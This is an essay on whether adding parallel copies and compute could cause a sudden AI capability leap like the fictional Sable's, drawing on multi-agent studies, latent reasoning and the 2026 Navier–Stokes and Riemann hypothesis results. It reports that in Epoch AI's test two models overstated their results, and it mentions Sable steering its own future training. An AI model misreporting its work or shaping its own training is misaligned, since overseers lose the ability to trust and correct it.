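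Later studies found similar limits. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests up to five agents in simulated physical environments, performance rose with team size and then fell, again with a fixed budget. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building apps used the fewest tokens per agent at a size of about eight. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where agents lost nothing by helping each other, GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell from 95% to 30% and o3's from 45% to 18% when the number of agents rose from 10 to 20, although the total output of competent models generally still rose.

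Long-term memory, which Sable has, doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents with long-term memory. Larger teams usually did better, but a team of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task.

A team can at least finish sooner when the task is easy to divide and every agent knows its part in advance. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams on jobs such as writing a library of mathematical functions. The speed-up was generally larger when more of the work could be done in parallel, as Amdahl's law predicts.

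Copies that talk to each other also become more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent copies a team is equivalent to. If *N* copies give answers with a correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The same correction appears in Chen and colleagues' theory of parallel streams. With *ρ* at 0.85, teams of thirty and thirty thousand copies are each equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

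In the main experiment, up to 30 copies of a small model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. Thirty debating copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. When the copies reread only their own answers, 30 were equivalent to about six independent ones on the arithmetic problems.

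A low number isn't always bad, because copies that all agree on the right answer also count as redundant. But debate also added little accuracy beyond what rechecking achieved. Rechecking alone raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and debate came within 3 points of the same result. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a placebo, in which copies saw answers to unrelated questions. On the arithmetic, this worked about as well as rechecking.

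Mixing different models made teams less redundant, but it may not make them more successful. In Kim and colleagues' smaller trial of mixed teams, those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed teams of debating peers gained 2 points.

Some teams have been far bigger. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues that went past 1,000 agents and found that the gains levelled off, and one of the large mathematics runs of 2026 used 10,000. In a team of 200,000, the agents couldn't all talk to each other, because they would form 20 billion pairs. They could instead report through a hierarchy. If each manager has ten subordinates, a result from the lowest level reaches the top in six steps. But every manager has to summarise, and if each summary keeps 80% of what matters, only about a quarter reaches the top.

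### Copies that read each other's working memory

Copies can avoid some of this loss by sharing their KV caches, which serve as their working memory, instead of writing messages. As a language model processes a token, its attention layers store two vectors for it in the cache: a key, which is used to find relevant tokens, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. To choose its next token, the model forms a query, compares it with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.

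Each copy of a model normally has its own cache. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) connected the caches so that several copies could read one another's text as it was being written. Their project page compares this to several people editing a shared document. A copy can respond to another's half-finished sentence without waiting for a message or processing the text again.

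Each copy sees the others' notes first and its own last, so the same note has a different position for each copy. This was a technical obstacle because many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle, and rotating all the stored keys again at every step would be slow. But how well a query matches a key depends only on the difference between their angles, so Rodionov and colleagues rotated the queries instead.

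The tests used two to four copies, mainly of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The copies were instructed to work together and avoid duplication, and were regularly prompted to check whether their work was redundant. On 817 mathematics problems with no obvious way to divide them, two copies reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than one, and adding a third and fourth increased the speed-up. Four copies together wrote about 69 tokens a second, compared with 20 for one.

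Working together mainly helped the copies reach good answers sooner. A single copy with 16,384 tokens already solved about 90% of a sample of these problems, and the experiment did not show the copies together solving problems that one copy could never solve.

It is still surprising that the method worked at all, because nobody had trained the models to read another copy's cache. GPT-4o rated the copies' collaboration from 1 to 6 and gave higher scores when they could see each other's unfinished thoughts rather than only completed steps, but no pair scored close to 6. The smallest models got distracted, and the method was less reliable with long texts.

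*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to newer models that replace part of the growing cache with a fixed-size table. Each token changes the table *S* into *SA* + *B*, where *A* controls what the model keeps and *B* is what it adds. Two updates in a row give *SA*₁*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂, which has the same form. A block of one copy's thoughts therefore reduces to a single update, which another copy can apply in one step. Because the table's size is fixed, it can't hold everything that thousands of copies have written.

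Yakushev and colleagues used their system for tasks that involve thinking and reacting at the same time, such as playing video games and monitoring a computer. The models could also design their own arrangement of parallel threads, though not yet reliably.

Other researchers have given ordinary teams of agents a shared memory. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) keeps one cache of messages for all the agents, and each model call can use any subset of those messages. In *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), one model combines the results of several workers by reading their caches instead of text. The system had to learn a correction for the workers' caches, and even then the reading model needed fine-tuning to use them.

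A shared cache fills up quickly. Sable's GPUs together produce 20 million vectors a second, so a model that could attend to a million at once would run out of room in a twentieth of a second. A system with many more than four copies has to select what each copy reads.

### Reasoning in vectors

One of Sable's vectors could hold over 15,000 times as many bits as a token. This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of reasoning in words, because a model writing words can also use the vectors in its cache. However, the results of its last layer can reach its first layer only through the token it has just written, while latent reasoning can pass back a whole vector.

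Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input. They first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write out its reasoning. Then they replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, trained the model again, replaced the second step, and so on.

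The table compares results on grade-school word problems and on ProsQA, a logic puzzle in which the model must find a path through a network of invented categories. "Length" is the average number of tokens or vectors the model produced.

| Method | Word problems | Length | ProsQA | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
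| Gradual training, no vectors | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

Coconut needed about a third as many steps as written reasoning. That is a small reduction considering how much a vector can hold. Even in the smallest GPT-2, a vector has 768 numbers and could store almost 800 times as many bits as a token.

Most of the gain on ProsQA must have come from the gradual training, because the model in the third row, which had the same training but used no vectors, did nearly as well. On the word problems the vectors clearly helped, but written reasoning was still better.

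Hao and colleagues found something that resembles parallel search inside a single model. They stopped Coconut partway through a puzzle and made it continue in words. After one vector, it gave the most likely next category a probability of only 0.33, so several were still possible. After two, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. A model that writes its reasoning has to pick one branch at each step, and in these puzzles it often picked the wrong one.

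So far this has worked only on a very small scale. Coconut used six vectors for a word problem, while each of Sable's GPUs produces 5.76 million in a night. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a successor, CODI, which learns to match the internal states of a model that reasons in words. The largest model in that study had 4 billion parameters.

Progress has been slow partly because these systems are hard to train. During training, a system can process all the tokens of a written solution at once, but it has to compute latent steps one after another because each depends on the last. Coconut also needed written solutions to learn from. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual replacement and trained it to use vectors from the start, it scored 14.4% on the word problems, no better than answering immediately.

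### Learning from the search

A company can also keep the results of a large run by training the model on the run's successful attempts. It can then repeat the process with the improved model.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way in 2017. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to test them, and training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen. About 5,000 chips generated the training data by running games in which AlphaZero played itself. After enough rounds, the network could immediately suggest moves that it had once needed a search to find.

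The gain can compound. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. A million attempts would give it a 63% chance of at least one success. Now suppose the company instead trains the model in rounds. In each round, it runs 1,000 attempts on easier problems and trains the model on the successes, which makes the model ten times as likely to solve the hard problem. After three rounds, the model's success rate on the hard problem is 1 in 1,000, and another 1,000 attempts give it the same 63% chance. The company has used 4,000 attempts plus the compute for training, instead of a million attempts.

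But the gains might shrink with each round, as they did for AlphaZero, whose rating climbed steeply and then levelled off. Suppose the first round multiplies the success rate by 10 and each later factor is the square root of the one before (about 3.2, then 1.8). Then the success rate can't rise more than a hundredfold, however many rounds there are, and the hard problem would still take around 10,000 attempts.

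Training on search results also depends on a good verifier, because a model trained on wrong answers learns to produce them. If no attempt succeeds, the model has nothing to learn from. Skill gained on problems with checkable answers may carry over to other tasks, but how far is uncertain.

Microsoft's rStar-Math put a language model with 7 billion parameters through four such rounds in 2025, and its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 59% to 90%. This gain overstates what the model learned from its own search, because the first round used solutions from a much larger DeepSeek model and the final score relied on search during the test.

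In reinforcement learning on a large cluster, many copies of a model attempt different problems, and the system combines what they learn into one update to the weights that every copy receives. This is the closest existing equivalent to the brains that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine sharing what they learn. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained the reasoning of its model Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the same number that Galvanic uses for Sable.

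Galvanic does this too. According to the passages that AI in Context quotes, the company plans to train Sable the next day on the answers from the overnight run. Sable repeats certain thoughts during the run so that this training will make its future versions have them more often. But Sable's memory also lets it learn during the night, before that training.

### What separates these systems from Sable

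Each kind of system has part of what the book describes, though no published system has all of it.

| System | Most copies or chips working together | What they share | When the others can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that send messages | 10,000 agents | Text | After reading a message |
| Shared working memory | 4 copies | Keys and values | At the next token |
| Reasoning in vectors | 1 copy | Nothing | Never |
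| Learning from search | A cluster of 200,000 GPUs | Changes to the weights | After a training update |
| Sable | 200,000 GPUs | Memories and what they learn | Apparently at once |

Companies have largely solved the engineering problem of using this many machines. Moving the data between them also looks like an engineering problem. At two bytes per number, each of Sable's GPUs would send out 3.3 megabytes of vectors a second, so each would receive about 655 gigabytes a second if they all shared every vector. A typical network connection for an H100 carries about 50 gigabytes a second. Faster links, or sending only one vector in thirteen, would close that gap.

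Using the data is much harder. By the end of the night there would be 1.15 trillion vectors. Comparing each new vector with all the earlier ones would take nearly 4,000 times as much arithmetic as 200,000 H100s can do in a night, even if the model made each comparison only once. So the system has to pick out a few useful vectors and ignore the rest.

Existing search software can quickly find vectors that resemble a query, but a useful result may not resemble the query. For example, a strand working on waves might need a lemma about prime numbers. Deciding which results to share with whom is difficult even for human researchers, and the experiments with debating copies suggest that sharing too freely makes the copies think alike.

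Training might teach copies what to share. Rodionov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as next steps, and for a handful of copies this looks like ordinary engineering. But with 200,000 copies and one final result, it is hard to tell which contributions helped. If a proof succeeds, the copy that found the main idea gets the same reward as thousands that contributed nothing useful. A method that assigned credit correctly at that scale, and kept improving as a company added copies, would probably be a discovery.

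Learning as fast as the book requires may need another advance. A message can immediately give every copy a new lemma, but it doesn't make them better mathematicians. Training can, but each update changes the weights only a little, and a new skill usually takes many examples. When one of Sable's strands succeeds at something, all of them seem to become more skilled immediately.

Perhaps Coconut's method of reasoning in vectors needs only larger models and faster training, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to train long chains of vectors without written solutions to imitate. Sable could do without reasoning in vectors, since a system could in principle pool written thoughts too.

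Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing internal states directly might change the limits they measured, since their agents could communicate only in words. A company that learned how to make such sharing work for thousands of copies would not have to wait for the hardware.

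## The large mathematics runs of 2026 as a test

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents work together on one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and they solved it in less than four days. No reported run is closer to Sable's night on the Riemann hypothesis. Two months later, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both results astonished people, but it is hard to tell how much of either came from running more machines.

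### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. People use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody could say whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. It might instead develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

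OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the singularity the company's agents found. A fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, stretching and spinning faster as it shrinks. The speed grows without limit, but the energy stays finite because less and less fluid is moving fast. If a ball of fluid halves in radius every time its speed doubles, its mass falls to an eighth and the energy in each gram rises fourfold, so its total energy halves. The construction is difficult because terms in the equations become enormous and have to cancel very precisely to keep the outside force smooth.

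OpenAI began its run on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It had been training a new model since August 28 and had seen what it called a "step change" in performance. It tried the model on every open Millennium problem, with separate groups of agents for different versions of each. Some of the Navier–Stokes groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that some flows don't. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group.

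OpenAI also gave its agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and found a singularity that needed no outside force. This surprised OpenAI, which moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

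After the groups had explored different approaches, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents then found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier and weaker model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

### Comparing the run with Sable's night

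The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates it at $2.7 million. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own model.

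| | OpenAI's run | Sable's night |
|---|---|---|
| Working at once | About 10,000 agents | 200,000 GPUs |
| Duration | 88 hours | 16 hours |
| Total output | 130 billion tokens | 1.15 trillion vectors |
| Output of each agent or GPU | 13 million tokens | 5.76 million vectors |
| Speed of each | 41 tokens a second | 100 vectors a second |
| Estimated cost | $2.7 million | $6.4 million to $12.8 million |

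Sable produces about nine times as much in total as OpenAI's run, but each of OpenAI's agents produced more than twice as much as each of Galvanic's GPUs. If a token is three quarters of a word, a person thinking at the pace the book assumes would need about 1,400 years to think as many words as OpenAI's run produced.

The speed of 41 tokens a second assumes that all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, but many joined partway through. If the Euler agents started with the first groups, they finished about 50 hours in, which left roughly 38 hours for the large Navier–Stokes effort. To write 13 million tokens in that time, an agent would need to produce 95 tokens a second, almost exactly Sable's speed.

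The real run is therefore within a factor of ten of the fictional one in scale. But its agents shared far less than Sable's strands, which all have each other's results immediately. Each agent sent about 270 messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. At 41 tokens a second, that is one message every 20 minutes. Most messages presumably went to only a few agents each. If every agent had received all 2.7 million messages, and each message was 100 tokens long, every agent would have had 270 million tokens to read, about twenty times what it wrote.

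People also did some of the coordination. OpenAI's researchers decided which problem looked most promising, moved the agents, gave them the Euler solution and arranged the exchange of ideas between groups. Nobody at Galvanic does any of this during Sable's night.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have finished the work in one night by using more machines. About 55,000 agents could have written the same number of tokens in sixteen hours, but the Navier–Stokes agents built on an Euler solution that had taken about 50 hours. A bigger team would have had to find that solution several times faster before it could start on the rest.

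### What the extra agents added

OpenAI changed the model and the number of agents at almost the same time. To find out how much each change mattered, it would have to run the new model on the same problem with 100 agents, and an older model with 10,000. It has published neither experiment, but other work from the same weeks gives a partial answer.

If the agents behind the Euler result also wrote 41 tokens a second, they used about 740 million tokens, less than 1% of what Navier–Stokes took. This suggests that the new model could already solve a major open problem with a fairly small team of agents.

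People using older models were already close. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They relied heavily on Claude and on Codex, where they mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison dates their breakthrough to August 15. By August 22 they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth outside force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. All this happened before OpenAI launched its first agent.

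Both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had shown by 2023 that the Euler equations can develop a singularity if the outside force is allowed to be rough. They combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that contains the singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth functions can add up to a rough one. For example, the waves sin(4ⁿ*x*)/2ⁿ are all smooth, but their sum over every *n* is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. The missing step was to combine the layers while keeping the total force smooth.

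That step was hard enough to be worth a million dollars, but the agents were finishing a programme that people had started, and they may have known where to look. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. It also reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to the outside force only after hearing about the pair's work. OpenAI denies having seen any of that work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

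The rumour was valuable even without leaked details, because OpenAI knew from it, before spending millions of dollars, that somebody had probably succeeded with something similar. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone with AI agents to find it. Nobody could have given Sable such a hint about the Riemann hypothesis.

The extra agents probably mattered. If the 10,000 agents had worked as 100 separate teams of 100, each with a 2% chance of finding the proof, the chance that at least one team succeeded would have been about 87%. Ordinary repeated attempts could therefore explain the success without any new ability that appears only in a large group. The agents may also have gained a lot by cooperating. We can't tell which explanation is right from one success at one team size.

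Results on the other Millennium problems suggest that extra compute helped most where the model was already close. OpenAI's list included the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). About 170 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, which would cost $3.5 million at the same price per token. That work produced the Euler proof, but OpenAI reported no solution to the other five Millennium problems. The trial was only partial, because OpenAI moved agents off other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

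The result surprised forecasters, including some at OpenAI. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher there. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had reported new results that seemed to favour "a more human path forward". People who followed the field closely had less reason to be surprised. By September 3, two days before the agents finished, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) was describing a mainly AI-generated solution as "increasingly realistic".

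It may also have been a large step along a curve, since OpenAI suddenly used a great deal of compute. The published record shows no break in the curve, but it also contains no curve for this model that would reveal one. The only abrupt change OpenAI reported was an improvement in the model from training, which it had already seen on its benchmarks when it launched the agents. Galvanic's surprise comes instead from running a finished model on more machines.

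### Most of the solved problems were cheap

AI helped solve many open problems in 2026, and Navier–Stokes was far from typical of them. Binder ranked problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous annual record was four. Among the top 300, the share of problems resolved has run at around 60% a year since May, up from roughly 1% a year before.

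Someone who saw only these totals might suppose that the AI companies had switched on enormous numbers of machines. Binder's cost estimates suggest otherwise.

| | Problems with data | Mean operations | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |
| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | $940 |
| Finding the Navier–Stokes solution | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | $2.7 million |

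At the Navier–Stokes price per token, $110 buys about 5 million tokens, less than half as many as each of the 10,000 agents wrote. The most expensive of the nine ordinary solutions would have cost about $330. Formalising a solution took, on average, more than eight times as much as finding one.

Binder calls these figures highly uncertain, because the companies don't publish their compute and only sometimes release numbers from which an outsider can estimate it. The figures also cover only successful solutions. If a company tried twenty problems at $110 each and solved one, the solution really cost $2,200. The sample is only nine problems, and the companies may be more willing to publish details of the cheap ones.

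But the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the typical solution to have used anything like as much compute as Sable did in its night. Most of the 2026 mathematical results therefore seem to have come from better models and better ways of using them. This fits AISI's hacking tests, where the largest jumps also came from new models.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 24,000 times as much compute as the average of the nine, a larger step than the 10,000-fold increase in the invented example at the start.

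We can roughly check whether a smooth curve could account for the result. Nobody has measured the elasticity of problem length with respect to compute for research mathematics, but AISI's figures for hacking imply one of 0.65. If mathematics had the same elasticity, 24,000 times as much compute would let a model handle problems about 700 times as long. Binder takes the human effort behind a typical solution to be at least one paper's worth, or 0.37 years of full-time research. Multiplying that by 700 gives about 260 years of one mathematician's time.

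Many mathematicians worked on Navier–Stokes over ninety years, so 260 years of work is not absurd. The calculation applies a rate from one field to another and extrapolates it very far, so it can't confirm that the curve was smooth. It does show that so much extra spending could have solved a much harder problem without a break in the curve.

### The Riemann hypothesis falls

Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis began with a much smaller run. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Mathematicians who couldn't prove this for all the zeros had tried to prove it for as large a share as possible.

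That share had grown slowly, from one third in 1974 to a little over two fifths in 1989 and five twelfths, about 41.7%, in 2020, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (冷眸, 2026, *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界*). In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%.

The request came from Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the prompt was to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The remaining details come from *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's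 work. From then on, Sumner mainly offered encouragement, along the lines of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

The two sessions together used 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. At the same price per token, they would have cost about $650. Claude raised the share by more than 25 percentage points, after mathematicians had raised it by 0.8 points in the previous 37 years.

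This would look like a break on a chart of the record, but it is weak evidence about the scaling curve. Claude combined methods that people had developed over decades, including some from quite recent papers, and nobody had plotted how the provable share depends on compute. The August result was a warning about how good the model had become, but it was a poor guide to when the hypothesis would be settled. The method Claude used can't go beyond about 68.2%, as 冷眸 notes, and Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof, so reaching 67.2% didn't mean that Claude was two thirds of the way to one.

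The proof came from a different approach. Alpöge announced it on November 20 in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes. The letter's timeline of advances starts with an idea from OpenAI, a result on "Stepanov determinants" announced on October 6. It ends 41 days later, on November 16, with another company's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of related functions.

Stepanov had found a way to prove an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials roughly take the place of whole numbers. The argument needs something with multiplicity, meaning that it is zero many times over at the same point, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at 3. Polynomials have this property, but Alpöge says it is hard to find among the whole numbers, because it would be something like differentiating them.

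Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain has √*X* links, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

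A leading number theorist chose the approach and Claude did much of the rest. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much compute this took, and argues that computing power was central to making the proof possible. It may have been, since Anthropic has a great deal of it, but the August run and most of Binder's successful runs were small. The title's claim about a $200 subscription is a guess.

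Without that number, nobody can say whether a large increase in compute explains the proof. If Anthropic spent millions of dollars in November after spending hundreds in August, much of the gain could have come from the extra compute. If it spent a few thousand, the better model, Alpöge's guidance and the new ideas from October probably mattered more. OpenAI had included the hypothesis in its expensive September effort and reported no solution, so spending alone hadn't been enough two months earlier.

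### Forecasts that missed

Either way, the result came much earlier than forecast. The Metaculus forecast was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks it slightly unfair to hold forecasters to these dates, because many of them don't update their numbers, but he doubts that they really expected it anywhere near 2026. Claude did no better. Asked about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

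The forecast should have changed more than it did. *Anthropic挑战黎曼猜想失败，但意外刷新一项数学纪录* (张, 2026) recalls that in July Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. Claude's bound on the zeros, the Euler proofs, Navier–Stokes and the October result followed. By then, a forecast nine years away was hard to defend, even though none of these results showed in which month the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved.

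After the proof, some forecasters overcorrected. Within about a week, a betting market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though 5% had been too low. If anything, these swings are evidence that forecasters have no reliable curve for predicting when famous problems will be solved.

Yudkowsky said that for three decades people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as an early warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below the weapons-grade level of 90%, though the same production line might soon reach it.

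Yudkowsky also argued that, after the proof, sceptics could no longer say that AI was only solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. Binder's figures support him. AI has solved problems at roughly similar rates throughout the top 300, and five of the ten most-studied problems have been solved since May.

His warning is about methods that carry over from mathematics to other work, above all to AI research. It doesn't depend on the Sable assumption, and it would be just as serious if Claude had found the proof on a single machine. A company could anticipate such progress by testing each new model on AI research. We can learn very little from the proof about what happens when a company adds machines.

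### A training method that the models couldn't find

A test from October gives a first indication of how well the methods carry over to AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently discovered and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars each to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

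These models were strong at mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used GPT-5.6 Sol on the Euler equations, and Claude Fable 5 had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture. A researcher can also train a model with a new training method and measure the result, so the method seems to be something one can "definitely test", as Yudkowsky puts it. But each test takes time and money, and a small gain can be luck. Lean would reject a faulty proof straight away, whereas an agent that misreads its experiments may build on an idea that doesn't work.

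Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. Both already had information about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

Epoch's test shows no jump of any kind. The models spent dozens of times what Binder estimates for a typical mathematical solution and got only a small part of the way. But the budget was a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, and neither model was as good as the one that solved it. The test doesn't show what 10,000 copies of that better model would have done with a few million dollars.

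## Whether a large gain would show first in small trials

Critics of the Sable story expect that a weak version of parallel scaling would arrive before a strong one, and that its developer would measure the weak version. Chain of thought, which Arnold offered as a precedent for parallel scaling, is a good test of this expectation because most of its history is public. Chain of thought took 32 months to go from a prompting trick to o1.

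### From a prompt to o1

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that including a few worked examples in the prompt makes a large language model better at arithmetic without extra training, because the model then writes out its working before it answers. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In May Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding the words "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 10% to 41%.

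This is probably the best historical evidence for the Sable assumption. The models were already trained, and a few dozen extra tokens per question revealed an ability that ordinary tests had missed. But the ability appeared in about the smallest trial anyone could run, which anybody with access to GPT-3 could repeat for a few cents.

Chain of thought did little for models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters, and some of them got worse because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and based their answers on it. A company that had tried the method only on small models might have dropped it, which gives the story some support.

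Researchers then used more compute on the same idea. In March 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, also at Google, had PaLM write 40 chains for each problem and chose the answer by vote, which raised its score to 74%. Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own chains that had reached the right answer. In May 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 explore a tree of partial solutions to a number puzzle, which raised its success rate from 4% to 74%. In the same month OpenAI described a model that graded each step of a solution. Given 1,860 attempts at each problem, this model picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 70% for voting.

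Most of the ingredients of o1 were public before its release, but outsiders couldn't tell how well they would work together in a large reinforcement-learning run. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had written to the board about a discovery linked to a project called Q*, and in July 2024 that the company was working on reasoning under the name Strawberry. OpenAI released o1 that September with a chart of accuracy against inference compute.

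| Period | What outsiders could see | What a leading lab could see |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Published results of prompting and voting | The same results, and its own unreleased models |
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Papers on search and grading, then rumours | Accuracy rising during its own training runs |
| September 2024 | o1's scores, and charts with no compute figures | The compute figures |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 | The next generation of reasoning models |

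DeepSeek's account gave outsiders their first detailed view of the training. During reinforcement learning, an experimental version of R1 improved from 16% to 71% on the AIME, a high school mathematics exam, and its answers grew steadily longer as it improved.

The critics are right about chain of thought. People used and measured weak versions for more than two years, and the company that built the strong one could watch it improve. But the weak versions were a poor guide to the size of the gain. The voting results of 2022 suggested that gains would level off, and o1 went beyond that level because its training improved what a single chain could do. Outsiders also knew least in the last few months before the release. A government that relied on published papers in the spring of 2024 would have known that reasoning was a promising direction, but not that a company was about to make it work.

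If parallel scaling follows the same course, four copies that share a working memory are somewhere around 2022.

### Advances that grow with scale

A small trial can also mislead because some methods help more as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this for training compute by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design common in language models before 2017. They trained small models of both kinds, with at most about 30 million parameters, and recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The gain from transformers is how many times as much compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss.

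The gain was 6.3-fold with about 10¹⁵ operations for the transformer and 26-fold with about 3 × 10¹⁶. A revision of the paper changes these figures to 7.9 and 29, but in both versions thirty times more compute made the gain about four times larger.

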